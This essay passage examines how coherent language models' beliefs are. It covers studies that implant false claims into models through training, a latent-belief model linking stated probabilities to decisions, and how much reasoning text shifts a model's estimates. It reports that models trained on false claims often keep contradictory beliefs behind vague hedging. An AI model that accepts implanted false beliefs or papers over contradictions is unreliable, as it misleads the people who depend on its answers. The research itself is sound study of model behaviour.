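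Two things could explain why switches are so rare. The weights may favour one side so strongly that nearly every trace begins and ends there. Or the first statement may keep the model on that side, because it remains in context for everything the model writes afterwards. In the second case, the text has a large effect, but only through its opening. Starting some traces with a sentence in favour of the other side would help to distinguish these explanations.

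Pointing out a contradiction didn't help much either. When the researchers described facts incompatible with an implanted claim, models often kept both, using vague phrases such as "this requires a nuanced understanding of". Detailed documents from a simulated web search did greatly reduce belief in the implanted claims, but documents supporting the false claims had a similarly large effect on a model that had never been trained on those claims. The search results seem to have worked because models generally accept such documents, not because they helped the model recognise its error.

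### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Slocum and colleagues studied beliefs they had implanted. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked instead whether a model's ordinary answers are consistent enough to treat as coming from one belief. They used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Nine models each answered 16 prompts per case, with 500 cases of each kind. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

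Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has one degree of belief, *z*, about each case. It is a latent variable, meaning that they can't observe it and have to infer it from the answers. For a decision prompt *j* with two options, the chance that the model takes action *a* (for example, recommending screening) is given by

log odds of *a* = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · log( *z* / (1 − *z*) )

The value of *z* varies only by case, while α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* vary only by prompt. β*ⱼ* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. If β*ⱼ* is 3 and α*ⱼ* is 4.16, the model will recommend screening about 8 percent of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when it is 0.2, and 95 percent of the time when it is 0.4.

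Smolin and Wilder tested whether *z* predicts answers not used to estimate it. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. These predictions would fail if a model relied on one belief when stating probabilities and an unrelated one when making decisions.

For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ranked two cases with different answers 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

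The researchers also tried predicting each model's decisions from two latent numbers per case instead of one. This should work better if a model holds two separate beliefs about the same patient and each guides different decisions. The second number made almost no difference for any model, so the weaker models' inconsistency looks more like noise than like a second belief.

#### Apparent contradictions

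Some answers that seem to contradict each other can still come from one belief. Smolin and Wilder asked for the same decision in three equivalent ways. They told the model to act if the probability was at least 20 percent, or that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or they offered a bet that won four points or lost one. Someone who wants to maximise the expected score should accept the bet if

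4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0

which is also true whenever *p* is above 20 percent.

Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet than to act on the stated threshold. They might call an event fairly likely and then refuse favourable odds on it. A single belief combined with a reluctance to bet explains this as well as a divided belief does, and Schwarz advises attributing divided beliefs only as a last resort. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

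#### What coherence leaves open

All 16 prompts asked the model to reason before answering, so it wrote many separate texts about the same patient. Capable models' answers still largely agreed, even though no reasoning text carried over from one prompt to the next. They agreed because the same weights received the same evidence each time, so a belief can persist across conversations without any single piece of reasoning persisting.

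But the evidence was always in the prompt, and it was not designed to conflict with what the model had learned. A model that judged every patient by age alone would also score well, since its answers would all rise and fall together. The prompts were also variations on one question. Moving from a probability to a bet is a smaller change of task than moving from using a law to criticising it, which is where the inverse-cube model's division appeared.

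### Branching after a stretch of reasoning

To find out how far beliefs differ between conversations, Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case without asking for a number. They sampled five such texts for each case and then five separate probability estimates from the end of each text. With 30 cases, this gave 750 estimates per model for each kind of case. They then calculated

share due to the text = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts)

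The typical share was about 0.5. A share of 0 would mean that estimates following the same text were no more alike than estimates following different texts, and a share of 1 would mean that the text completely determined the estimate.

This is good evidence that reasoning text can change a belief. All five texts about a case started from the same prompt and therefore the same activations. They differed only because the software picks tokens partly at random, so any consistent difference between the later estimates must have come from what the model had written. If the model's estimate had been fixed before it wrote anything, the share would have been close to 0.

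The result doesn't show which part of the text mattered. A text might contain a careful argument about one player's votes, or it might call the player suspicious early and then repeat the verdict. The share of variance also doesn't measure how far the beliefs moved, because half of the variance is a small amount if all the estimates lie between 28 and 32 percent.

In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 20 texts per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. They then predicted some of the answers from others that followed either the same text or a different text about the same case. Answers from a different text predicted fairly well, but answers from the same text generally did better, sometimes by a lot. So a model's belief about a case is partly shared across its conversations and partly specific to the conversation in which it wrote the text. Smolin and Wilder ran these experiments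 only on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so the results don't show how large the conversation-specific part is in the most capable models they tested.

### What this means for the behavioural view

An interpretationist can accept this split. On this view, we can attribute a degree of belief to the model if it predicts what the model does in all its conversations about a patient. If reasoning raises the estimate but the higher figure predicts only what the model does in the rest of that conversation, the added confidence belongs to the conversation. So for an interpretationist, a reconciling passage can produce a real belief within one conversation without changing what the model believes across conversations.

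Capable models may also be more coherent than older experiments suggest. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the more capable models were more coherent. The comparison with the inverse-cube model is less informative, because Slocum and colleagues deliberately trained that model on a claim that contradicted the rest of its knowledge. They also found that larger models held implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, so capability alone doesn't seem to remove a false belief.

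Size alone also doesn't make a model's beliefs more stable as a conversation grows. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, ACL, 2026) tested whether a model's belief stays the same when more text is added to its context. In most such tests, a model that can't solve the problem looks inconsistent for that reason alone. Tsujimura and colleagues avoided this by using multiple-choice questions on which any option could be correct, so all that mattered was whether the model's later beliefs were consistent with its earlier ones.

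Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. The researchers conclude that consistency of belief and consistency on the surface aren't necessarily linked. So when a passage weighs the leaflet against the model's memory, the quality of its reasoning is weak evidence of whether the model will stay consistent with its verdict later in the conversation.
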